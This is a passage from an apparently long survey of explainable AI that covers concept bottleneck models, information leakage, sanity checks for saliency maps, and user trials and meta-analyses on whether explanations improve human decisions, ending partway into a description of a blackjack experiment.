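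Automatic methods can also easily produce far too many concepts. Knab and colleagues report that the discovered sets often have hundreds or thousands of entries, and that many papers report accuracy without accounting for the size of the set, which favours large sets. Bogani and colleagues showed their participants only six concepts, citing work by Ramaswamy and colleagues on how long lists put people off. Even in a list of six, a concept's value can be ambiguous. A zero for "striped chest" might mean that the chest is plain, that the evidence is weak, or that a branch hides the chest, and most models don't distinguish these.

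With a list this short, the species may differ in some way that none of the six concepts covers. The model then either makes more mistakes or conveys the missing information by another route.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

The sparrow example assumed that the value for "white throat" contains information about the throat and nothing else. Most models pass on a score, such as 0.91, instead of a yes or no, and this leaves room for more. During joint training the encoder could come to give 0.91 to white-throated birds of one species and 0.97 to those of the other, and the predictor could learn to use the difference. Researchers call this leakage. One form of it has a simple definition:

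*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that the model's version of the concept, *Ĉ*, contains more information about the answer *Y* than the true concept *C* does. A concept's value can also contain extra information about other concepts.

Leakage undermines both the explanations a bottleneck model gives and the user's ability to correct its concepts. Someone who reads "white throat: yes" gets a misleading account of why the model chose that species. And if a user replaces 0.91 with 1, the hidden information is lost, so the answer may change for no reason the user can see. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the picture. Its evidence came from explanation methods that have their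 own faults, but later work also found leakage.

In some models the concepts may do no work at all. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that a "linearity problem" lets recent models bypass their concepts entirely. A little algebra suggests how. If the concept values are a linear function of the picture's internal vector, *c* = *Az*, and the predictor is also linear, then

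answer scores = *Bc* = (*BA*)*z*

With enough concepts, training can find a *B* that makes *BA* the best linear classifier on *z*, almost regardless of what the concepts mean. A list of random words might do nearly as well as a list of bird parts. Tapli and colleagues insert a non-linear layer between the concepts and the predictor so that accuracy depends on whether the concepts are relevant.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, although most researchers regard it as a defect to remove. Real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, and a model limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. For example, a model will struggle to recognise reptiles if its list omits "scales". The paper therefore defends "benign leakage", in which the representation retains the information that the list leaves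 out but keeps it separate from the part that a user changes when correcting a concept.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a penalty for wrong answers that remain after every listed concept has its true value:

penalty = average error of *f* when *C* is set to its true values

The test used the bird data with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 additional, unnamed activations was right 73% of the time, compared with 48% for a model designed to avoid leakage. The model with the extra activations detected the 22 concepts almost as well, and corrections still improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as between two leak-free models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the penalty, the average was 2.0.

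This is strong evidence that people can correct a model despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain the model's answers. The five largest weights can match even when 500 smaller ones together have a large effect on the answer, and the unnamed activations presumably account for much of the 25-point gain in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions from an incomplete list of concepts. But if a model uses only 22 concepts, those concepts fully account for its answers, including the wrong ones.

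Which model is better depends on what the person is doing. A birdwatcher who wants the right species would sensibly choose the model that scores 73% over the one that scores 48%. An applicant contesting a refused loan would be in a worse position, because the listed concepts might all look reasonable while an unnamed activation that encoded the applicant's postcode decided the case. The European court required a description of the procedure "actually applied", and the bank's list of concepts might not provide one.

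### Checks to run before recruiting anyone

A team can reject many bad explanations without a trial. The simplest check is to break the model and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed its saliency maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so an explanation of it should look different. Plain maps of how sensitive the network's score was to each pixel did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any network.

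In a second test, the researchers trained a network on data with shuffled labels, so that it could do well only by memorising them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge either test. With some methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original. Someone glancing at such a map could easily mistake it for a real explanation.

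An explanation that fails the test can't be used to debug that model, but the result may be different on other data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the pictures, and that guided backpropagation passes when each picture contains several objects and only one determines the label. A team should therefore run the test on its own task. For the zebra score, this means repeating the whole procedure on a network with random weights. If stripes still scored 0.80, the score would not be evidence of what the network learned in training.

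*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to sparse autoencoders. It compares normal ones with restricted versions that kept some parts fixed at random values or close to them. On a standard automatic measure of how interpretable the features are, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. On a test of editing what a language model represents, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. The restricted versions were not entirely random, because one let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point and all of them still trained their other parts. The results show that a high score on these measures is poor evidence that the features are real, which matters to anyone who picks concepts by such scores, but they don't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing.

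The team also checks whether the explanation stays the same when they repeat the procedure with different random pictures, a different starting point for training, or a trivial change to the input. Kim and colleagues mention that adding a constant to every pixel value can change some saliency maps significantly. An explanation that changes this easily can't be a reliable guide to the model. But a stable explanation can be consistently wrong, as the "CEO" vector would be if every set of photographs showed people in suits. Having two people collect the examples separately would help.

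Researchers can also intervene on the supposed cause. In a bottleneck model, changing "striped chest" from 0 to 1 is bound to change the answer, because the predictor gives it a weight of 2.5. Researchers learn more by editing the stripes out of the photograph and checking whether the concept value falls. If it doesn't, the encoder is responding to something else, perhaps the bird's overall shape. They need to test the zebra score this way too, because it describes a tiny movement inside the network, not the effect of removing stripes from an image.

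Geng and colleagues built such a test into their method for finding concepts. They blur part of a picture and check whether an internal feature switches off. If it stays on, they try a larger area, and if no area switches it off, they leave the feature without a location. This rules out regions that merely tend to appear alongside a feature. It can't show that the whole region matters, since blurring enough of a picture would switch off almost any feature. Blurred pictures are also unlike those the network trained on. Even a clear result is only about the model, and the cause it identifies may not matter to the person who has to make a decision.

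The automated check closest to testing an explanation on people uses a simulated user. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes training a machine-learning model, called an agent, to do the task of a user-study participant. The researchers prepare many cases, each with the information a participant would see and the right answer. They train one agent for each kind of explanation and compare the agents' accuracy on new cases.

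For the mock loan refusals, each case would contain the applicant's records, the letter and an explanation, and the agent would predict whether the bank's data contains an error. Suppose agents were right 95% of the time when the explanation listed the data the bank had used, and 52% when it only advised the applicant to owe $4,000 less. The team could then drop the advice from this trial, because it seems to contain almost no information about whether the data is wrong. Chen and colleagues tried their method on predicting a model's output, judging how a change to the input would affect that output, and spotting faults in training data. When agents did clearly better with one explanation than with another, people did too.

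An agent's accuracy is a rough estimate of how much a good reasoner could extract from an explanation, much like the ceilings that Guo and colleagues calculate, but it doesn't show how much a person would extract. The agent trains on many cases with the answers attached, and it lacks human biases such as boredom or trusting a model because a heatmap looks impressive. Chen and colleagues deliberately left such biases out, and they intend the method to help plan studies with people, not replace them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also describes replacement as not yet realistic. A low score isn't conclusive either, because a radiologist may recognise something in an explanation that the agent's training never covered.

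An explanation could pass all of these checks and still be useless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point about the randomisation tests, and Vaughan and Wallach's experiment with apartment prices illustrates it for the other checks. The visible weights would have changed if the researchers had randomised the model, and they stayed the same each time they were shown. Changing a weight would have changed the predicted price, and a simulated user could have learned to calculate that price almost exactly. Yet seeing the weights made people worse at catching large mistakes.

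## Testing whether explanations improve people's decisions

Researchers found the problem with the visible apartment weights by showing the weights to some people and not to others. No automated check could have revealed it. Trials like this give the most direct evidence of whether an explanation helps, but many of them compare the wrong groups, recruit too few people or report an average that hides differences in the results.

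### Designing the trial

Suppose a bank wants to know whether explanations help its loan officers, who see an application and the model's recommendation and then approve or refuse the loan. Researchers can use old loans, because the bank knows which borrowers repaid. (Old loans cover only people the bank approved, so the results may not hold for the kind of applicant it used to refuse.) The researchers divide the officers at random into three groups:

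- officers who decide alone
- officers with label-only support, who see the model's recommendation but no explanation
- officers who see the same recommendation with an explanation

The effect of the explanation is the difference in performance between officers who see it with the recommendation and officers who see only the recommendation. Comparing the first group with officers who decide alone would mix the effect of the explanation with that of the recommendation. In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, for example, the predicted label alone produced half the gain of the label and heatmap together.

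Researchers still need the officers who decide alone, because complementary performance means that an officer and the model together do better than either would separately. These officers also provide a baseline for over-reliance. With only two options, researchers can't tell an officer who gave in to the model from one who would have made the same mistake unaided. If unaided officers choose the model's wrong answer on 30% of the applications it gets wrong, and officers who see its recommendation choose it on 60%, the model's influence accounts for only about half of the second group's errors.

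Researchers often report random assignment poorly. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, checked 33 experiments with a standard tool for judging the risk of bias in randomised trials. Seventeen had a low risk, twelve raised some concerns and four had a high risk. In many, the researchers didn't explain how they had assigned people to groups or check that the groups were alike at the start. In others, they dropped participants after assigning them or had no analysis plan on record. Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because what people learn from explanations in one round can affect their decisions in the next.

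Researchers also have to choose how often the model is wrong. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 300 online participants to imagine working in a university's student support office and to judge from the records of 15 students whether each would graduate or drop out. In a pilot, people were right about 70% of the time, while even simple machine-learning models were right more than 95% of the time. Participants who noticed such a gap could do well by accepting every prediction, so the study used a simulated AI that was wrong about four of the 15 students.

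A model that errs often gives researchers plenty of mistakes to study, but people may treat it differently from one that errs once in twenty cases. Everyone in this experiment also saw the same four mistakes, so the results may depend on peculiarities of those four students. Drawing each participant's cases from a larger pool would reduce that risk.

Participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation, because someone whose mistakes at work have serious consequences may read it much more carefully than an online worker would. Researchers should also base part of the pay on how good participants' decisions are, and tell participants the scoring rule in advance. People who earn the same for any answer have little reason to read an explanation.

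The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Researchers often express effects as *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. A common rule of thumb for a good (80%) chance of detecting a real effect is

people per group ≈ 16 / *g*²

If officers' individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an improvement of 8 points is a *g* of 0.8, and 25 officers per group are enough to detect it. An improvement of one point is a *g* of 0.1, and detecting it takes 1,600 officers per group. Few experiments on explanations are nearly that large, so when one finds no effect, the explanation may still have helped a little.

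### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose the bank's model is right on 80% of applications. Let *a* be the share of its right recommendations that officers accept, and *b* the share of its wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision, so

team accuracy = 0.8 × *a* + 0.2 × (1 − *b*)

The table shows invented results for label-only support and two explanations. The last column assumes that officers behave the same way with a model that is right only 60% of the time.

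| Support | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Team accuracy, model 80% right | Team accuracy, model 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 90% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Persuasive explanation | 95% | 75% | 81% | 67% |
| Discriminating explanation | 95% | 40% | 88% | 81% |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy by one point, which might look like a small success in a study that reported only the average. But the officers now accept three quarters of the model's mistakes, and they would have been right 80% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation without reading it. With the discriminating explanation, officers accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, so they contribute something the model lacks.

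When a model is right 80% of the time, a one-point rise in how often people accept its right answers offsets a four-point rise in how often they accept its wrong ones. So an explanation that merely makes people more compliant can look helpful when the model is good. With the weaker model, the same explanation lowers accuracy by three points. Researchers should therefore report *a* and *b* separately, and a bank should be suspicious of any study that doesn't.

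### Satisfaction, trust and prediction tests

Asking people whether an explanation helped them is much easier than testing whether it improved their decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020), which uses "proxy tasks" to mean artificial tasks such as prediction tests, studied decisions about nutrition, such as judging how much fat a meal contains. According to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), people who saw the AI's predictions were more accurate than people who didn't, whether or not they also saw explanations.

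Later experiments suggest that people's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to whether it improves their decisions. Cau and Spano compared four kinds of explanation for loan decisions. Participants found counterfactual explanations less understandable but made more accurate decisions with them, so a bank that chose an explanation by asking users how understandable it was might have rejected the one that led to better decisions. Spillner and colleagues found that participants' answers to a trust questionnaire correlated only weakly with how often they followed the AI. In *In Search of Verifiability*, a review of experiments on AI advice, Fok and Weld (2023) note that explanations can make people more confident and more convinced of an AI's usefulness without improving their decisions.

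An explanation can improve people's scores on a prediction test without improving their decisions, or the other way round. In the apartment experiment, being able to guess the model's output didn't help people catch its mistakes. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, found the reverse with 236 people who estimated house prices. One type of explanation improved people's estimates while they could see the model's prediction. When the researchers later hid the prediction and asked people to guess it, no group that had seen explanations did significantly better than the group that had seen none.

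A prediction test is reasonable for someone who needs to predict what a model will do, such as an engineer deciding where to use it. But a loan officer already sees the model's recommendation and has to decide whether it is right.

### What the early experiments found

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, including Vaughan and Wallach, ran the apartment experiment, which provides some of the clearest evidence that a readable model doesn't necessarily help its users. Fok and Weld add that, in the experiments they reviewed, whether people were given a readable model or an explanation added afterwards had no significant effect on their performance. These findings weaken any claim that readability by itself helps users, but they don't refute Rudin's case for readable models, much of which concerns experts who inspect a model before it is used.

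Many other early experiments used models that were far more accurate than the participants. People in such experiments can become more accurate by blindly following the model. Fok and Weld found that explanations in these experiments never made a person and model together more accurate than the model alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

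Teams in this experiment did better than either the person or the AI alone, which is rare. They also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence score, and adding explanations brought no detectable improvement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which reanalysed the LSAT results, reports that explanations raised performance when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, two effects that cancel out in an average.

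The reanalysis also found that people accepted the AI's answers too often, but that this wasn't the main reason they fell short of the best possible score. The loan model, which is right 80% of the time, illustrates how this could happen. An officer who accepts a random 80% of its recommendations is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while one who accepts the same number but rejects only the wrong ones is always right. Telling the first officer to trust the model less would do little, because the officer's problem is choosing which recommendations to reject.

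### What the experiments show together

The best-known synthesis is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments yield 370 effect sizes, meaning individual comparisons, and 142 of these (38%) involve an explanation. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe the 370 as studies, and say about half gave people an explanation.

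On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). When people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for the two together. The AI was also right 73% of the time on photographs of birds, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule advice about it. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow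 from accuracy alone, and an expert can be overconfident.

AI explanations made no significant difference to how well teams performed. Compared with the better partner working alone, teams scored −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to give less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. However, the comparison is mostly between experiments that also differ in their tasks, models and participants, so it is weak evidence about the effect of adding an explanation to a given model.

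Haag's meta-analysis is better suited to that question because it compares groups with and without explanations within the same experiments. It covers 27 articles about decisions that are either right or wrong, and leaves out experiments that asked people to predict the model's output. People who had both AI and explanations did better than people without any help (*g* = 0.52). But across 7,706 participants, people who saw explanations with the AI's answer did only slightly better than people who saw the answer alone (*g* = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this is an improvement of 0.9 points.

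Even that average gain may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns about bias, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that score each feature, counterfactuals, and examples of similar cases. The average could still combine a few explanations that help a lot with others that do harm. Some results did differ sharply from the rest, but removing the five most extreme left the average almost unchanged, at 0.10.

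By the rule of thumb above, a trial would need nearly 2,000 people per group to detect an effect of 0.09 reliably. A bank could reasonably decide that such a small effect isn't worth looking for, particularly if explanations slow its officers down.

### Newer experiments and language models

These syntheses mostly cover models that sort cases into categories or estimate a number. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published a meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, such as language models. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them. The overall pattern resembled the earlier one. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most experiments didn't test the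 AI alone.

This time, people gained more from AI when it came with an explanation (*p* = 0.002). This could mean that a language model's explanations are more useful than a heatmap, perhaps because they can include facts and arguments that a reader can check. But the gain is measured against people working alone, so it combines the effect of the explanation with the effect of the AI's answer. The experiments with explanations may also have used better models or more suitable tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. The finding is a good reason to run trials that give everyone the same answer from a language model but show only some people its explanation.

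The analysis also found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between the two groups. Results from crowdworkers may therefore underestimate how much professionals would gain from current systems, though they don't show whether that gain would come from explanations.

Experiments with older kinds of model have continued too. Cau and Spano had 288 people judge eight loan applications each, with no AI, with an AI's answer, or with the answer and one of four kinds of explanation. Explanations that scored each feature did not improve accuracy over the other conditions. Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy, increased people's reliance on the AI and reduced their mental effort when the AI was right. A high confidence score from the AI also made people follow it more and think less hard. With only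 about 48 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.6 or more. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it, so someone should repeat this one with more people before a bank acts on it.

Röber and colleagues tested a new kind of counterfactual that gives a range for each feature instead of a single value. People who saw these ranges estimated house prices significantly better than people who saw no explanation, while the improvement with single-value counterfactuals narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.079). Röber and colleagues call the ranges clearly superior to the other explanations, but the different types did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment therefore supports further research on ranges more than it supports a bank choosing them over other explanations.

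In a later part of the same experiment, people chose whether to make each estimate themselves or leave it to the AI. Those who had seen ranges left more estimates to the AI, which probably helped them, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house. People then left more than half of the estimates to the AI, whichever explanation they had seen.

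### Why explanations so often fail

Perhaps explanations persuade people whether or not the model is right. Fok and Weld cite experiments in which simply including an explanation increased people's trust, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, a study of decisions under uncertainty, concludes that transparency increases reliance more readily than it corrects beliefs. The LSAT results fit this hypothesis, as does the random heatmap, which made people follow the model almost as often as a real heatmap did. The apartment experiment doesn't fit, because people followed the model about equally whether or not they could see its weights.

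Another possibility is that people hardly read explanations. Checking an explanation takes effort, and a person with 15 cases to finish may glance at the highlighted words and move on. If this were the main problem, making people think before they accept advice should help. Doing so has had mixed results, which the next part of this section describes.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the answer. Their example is an AI that reports whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws a path, the person can trace it in seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall. The person and the AI together can then do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) used a maze task of this kind in *Explanations Can Reduce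 Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, and Fok and Weld count it among the cases where explanations helped. A faulty path proves only that the AI's explanation is wrong, since there might still be another way through.

A loan officer may learn from a list of important features that income mattered most to the model, but this doesn't establish whether the applicant will repay. A list that matches what the officer already believes may simply reinforce that belief, and the officer may explain away a list that doesn't.

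Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier papers by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, a person working with the AI outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. The tasks included trivia questions, questions with answers taken from Wikipedia, and mazes. In the other 24, the person and AI together outperformed both in only three, and in those three they also did so without explanations.

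This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, and it isn't always obvious where one belongs. They classified the LSAT explanations as not allowing verification, although a written argument about a logic question seems like something a careful reader could check. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) is also hard to fit into the theory. Its participants thought aloud while working on two prediction tasks. Explanations that scored features increased over-reliance, but examples of similar cases helped human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone. A similar case may give people a reason to doubt a prediction, even though it doesn't prove one right. For instance, they may notice that the supposedly similar person differs in a way they know is important.

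So it seems too strong to say that explanations help only when they allow verification, unless verification includes any good evidence for or against an answer. Fok and Weld partly allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree, and this weaker theory is useful to a team designing an explanation. For example, an explanation can't prove that a borrower will repay a loan, but if it lists the data the model used, a loan officer can check whether the applicant still owes a debt that the model counted. This might expose some of the model's mistakes.

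Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to these decisions. That is true for the maze, where a valid path stays valid even if the AI found its answer some other way. But faithfulness does matter to an applicant contesting a refusal, who needs to know whether the model really used the postcode.

Finally, the task may have left little room for explanations to improve people's decisions. Researchers can partly check this in advance with the calculation that Guo and colleagues propose. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with saliency maps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the design of the explanation had surprisingly little effect. If a model is right 95% of the time and people are right 70% of the time, the best policy may be to accept every answer, and an explanation can only help people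 do that. Spillner and colleagues faced this situation and had to weaken the AI to have something to study. But lack of room for improvement can't easily explain the LSAT result, because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a good explanation could have pointed out a lot.

Different accounts can be true of different experiments, and sometimes several are true of the same one. Verification best explains why a few explanations succeed, and persuasion best explains why people accept more wrong answers along with the right ones. A trial can help tell the accounts apart. If a random explanation works as well as the real one, the real one is probably just persuasive. If people do better when they have to examine the explanation, they probably weren't reading it before. If they examine it and still can't tell right answers from wrong ones, the team needs a different explanation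 or a different task.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Researchers have tried changing how people receive advice as well as what the explanation contains. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three such methods, which they called cognitive forcing: delaying the AI's answer, letting people choose whether to see it, and making them commit to their own answer first. According to Spillner and colleagues, having people decide first reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. They also describe two other encouraging experiments. In one, people who decided first performed better with the AI than people who immediately saw its answer and an explanation. In the other, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often, though this is an improvement only if the answers they rejected were wrong.

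Spillner and colleagues then tested the method in an experiment where half the participants decided before seeing the AI's answer and half saw it immediately. They separately varied whether participants saw an explanation. Deciding first increased over-reliance. Explanations increased stated trust only among participants who decided first, so a result about explanations from one procedure may not hold for the other.

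It isn't clear why the method backfired. Some participants may have made the same mistake as the AI on their first try and taken the matching answer as confirmation. If so, deciding first would be risky in any task where people and the model tend to find the same cases hard. The explanations can't have helped much with the AI's mistakes either, because the researchers always chose the three facts about a student that best supported the AI's answer, even when it was wrong.

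The method has drawbacks even when it works. Every case requires two decisions, and a loan officer with a few minutes per application may not have time for both. Buçinca and colleagues' participants reported less trust in the AI when they had to decide first. According to Cau and Spano, the benefits may go mainly to people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking hard. In the 2021 experiment, people low in this trait performed worse and found the task more demanding. Cau and Spano found no such difference in their own loan experiment, but they didn't make anyone decide first.

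Deciding first does produce a judgement that the AI hasn't influenced, which is useful. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements often gives better results than either alone. A bank could record the officer's first answer and let a program weigh it against the model's, based on how often each has been right about similar loans. The officer wouldn't have to decide when to defer to the model, which is the step people find hardest. But the officer would no longer make the final decision, which would remove much of the reason for explaining anything to them.

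A further step is to divide the cases between the person and the AI. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe in their 2024 analysis, an AI learned to predict how well a person would classify each picture. It kept the pictures it predicted it would classify better and passed the rest to the person. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* also found larger gains when people and AI did separate parts of a task, although this finding is as exploratory as the one about explanations.

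Some ways of dividing work between people and AI don't work well. In another experiment, people edited summaries written by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote from scratch. If a bank lets a model decide some applications by itself, the GDPR also generally allows those applicants to ask for a person to reconsider their cases. That person will have to judge the model's answer, probably with an explanation beside it.

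## What happened when people were given concept-based explanations

If explanations help when people can check them, as Fok and Weld argue, concept-based explanations should help. For example, people can see whether a bird in a photograph has a striped chest even if they don't know the species. But researchers have seldom tested whether concept-based explanations improve decisions. Most user studies have tested whether people find them clear or can use them to predict a model's output. Bogani and colleagues single out only two earlier studies that measured how well people did a task, and they criticise both for small groups and missing comparisons.

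### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments of their own, with 705 online participants in total. In one, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Both experiments used a concept bottleneck model, which detects concepts and predicts its answer from them alone. The model had six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. There were four groups:

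- people with no help
- people with label-only support
- people who saw the model's answer and its six concept values but could not change them
- people who could also edit the concept values and see whether the model's answer changed

Each person judged ten items, and the researchers made sure the model was right about eight of them, so someone who accepted all the model's answers would score 80%. Participants got no feedback on their own answers, and the five most accurate in each group won a £5 bonus.

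| Support | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. For birds, both groups with concepts did significantly better than people with no help, while the label-only group did not. But when compared directly, overall accuracy with concepts did not differ significantly from accuracy with the label only in either experiment, so these results do not show that concepts help more than the label alone.

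Concepts may still add something, since all four differences favour them, by two to four percentage points. With about 90 people per group, the rule of thumb for sample sizes suggests that the experiments could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more, and Haag's average effect for explanations was 0.09. Uneven exclusions may also have hidden part of a benefit. In the bird experiment, the researchers excluded 196 people who failed an attention check, of whom 130 had no help, 38 had only the label, and 28 had concepts. If careless people are also less accurate, the exclusions raised accuracy more in the comparison groups than in the groups with concepts.

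Concepts helped most clearly on the emails that the model got wrong. People with fixed concepts judged 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (*p* = 0.047). People with no help did about as well as those with fixed concepts, so the concepts seem to have prevented the over-reliance that the label alone produced. I am less confident in this result because the editable group saw the same concepts but did not do significantly better than the label-only group.

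In the bird experiment, by contrast, the benefit came from photographs that the model got right. Accuracy on these was 74% with no help, 85% with the label, and about 90% with concepts. On photographs that the model got wrong, people with fixed concepts did no better than people with only the label. The overall figures imply that both groups were right about half the time on these photographs, compared with roughly 70% for people with no help, although these differences were not significant. So concepts may have helped people reject wrong answers about emails and accept right answers about birds. If concepts generally made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, both improvements should have appeared in both experiments.

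### Whether editing the concepts helps

Koh and colleagues expected that people would work with models more effectively if they could correct concepts. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 for emails and 30 of 86 for birds). When the researchers excluded these people from the bird experiment, accuracy in the editable group rose from 83% to 86%, just significantly better than with label-only support (*p* = 0.049). The claim that concepts improve overall accuracy more than a label does is based on this result.

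People who choose to edit may be more motivated than people who don't, and might have done better with any kind of support. The label-only group still included its least motivated members, because there was no way to identify them in that condition. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since excluding non-editors from the email experiment did not produce a comparable improvement.

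Their supplementary tables weaken this reply. Dropping the non-editors raised the odds of a right answer, relative to people with no help, from 1.65 to 2.04 times for emails and from 1.98 to 2.69 times for birds. The increase was larger for birds, but it happened in both experiments, as self-selection would predict.

The rise to 86% came more from photographs the model got right than from those it got wrong, although Bogani and colleagues say it came mainly from people resisting the model's mistakes. Accuracy rose by five points, from 60% to 65%, where the model was wrong, and by only two points where it was right. But the model was right on 80% of the photographs, so the two-point rise added more to the total (0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, against 0.2 × 5 = 1 point). After the exclusions, the editors' advantage over the label-only group was significant only where the model was right.

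A fairer test of editing compares everyone who could edit with everyone who saw the same concepts but couldn't. The difference was zero for emails and one percentage point for birds.

People edited the concepts fairly sensibly. In the bird experiment, they changed 33% of the concept values that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. When people had edited at least one concept, they were right more often about birds (88%, compared with 79% when they hadn't), but they were not right more often about emails. The difference for birds may partly reflect which photographs people chose to make edits for, since the species may also be easier to identify in photographs where the model's mistakes are easy to spot.

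Still, people left two thirds of the wrong bird concepts uncorrected, whereas simulated users usually correct all of them. The bird model identified all 59 test photographs correctly when it was given the true values of all six concepts. Bogani and colleagues' participants, who had to find the wrong values themselves, scored 83%. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) reports a similar simulation with cancer scans, in which perfect corrections improved the diagnosis of lung nodules considerably but of breast masses only slightly.

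The interface may have made this harder. The researchers had trained the bird model to detect a brown crown, but participants saw the label "crested head", which the instructions defined as a tuft of raised feathers. Someone who correctly saw no tuft could therefore have "corrected" a value that was about colour. The display also showed each concept only as present or absent, although the model used how strongly it detected each one. As the instructions warned, the same set of concepts could lead to different answers, which must have made the explanation harder to learn from.

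### Dermatologists and blackjack players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, also let people edit concepts. They asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play blackjack with a model's advice, and counted a move as right if it matched a standard strategy guide. They split the participants into eight groups of 13. Half the groups had an accurate model and half had a less accurate one. The groups also differed in whether they saw concepts, could edit them, or saw saliency maps as well.

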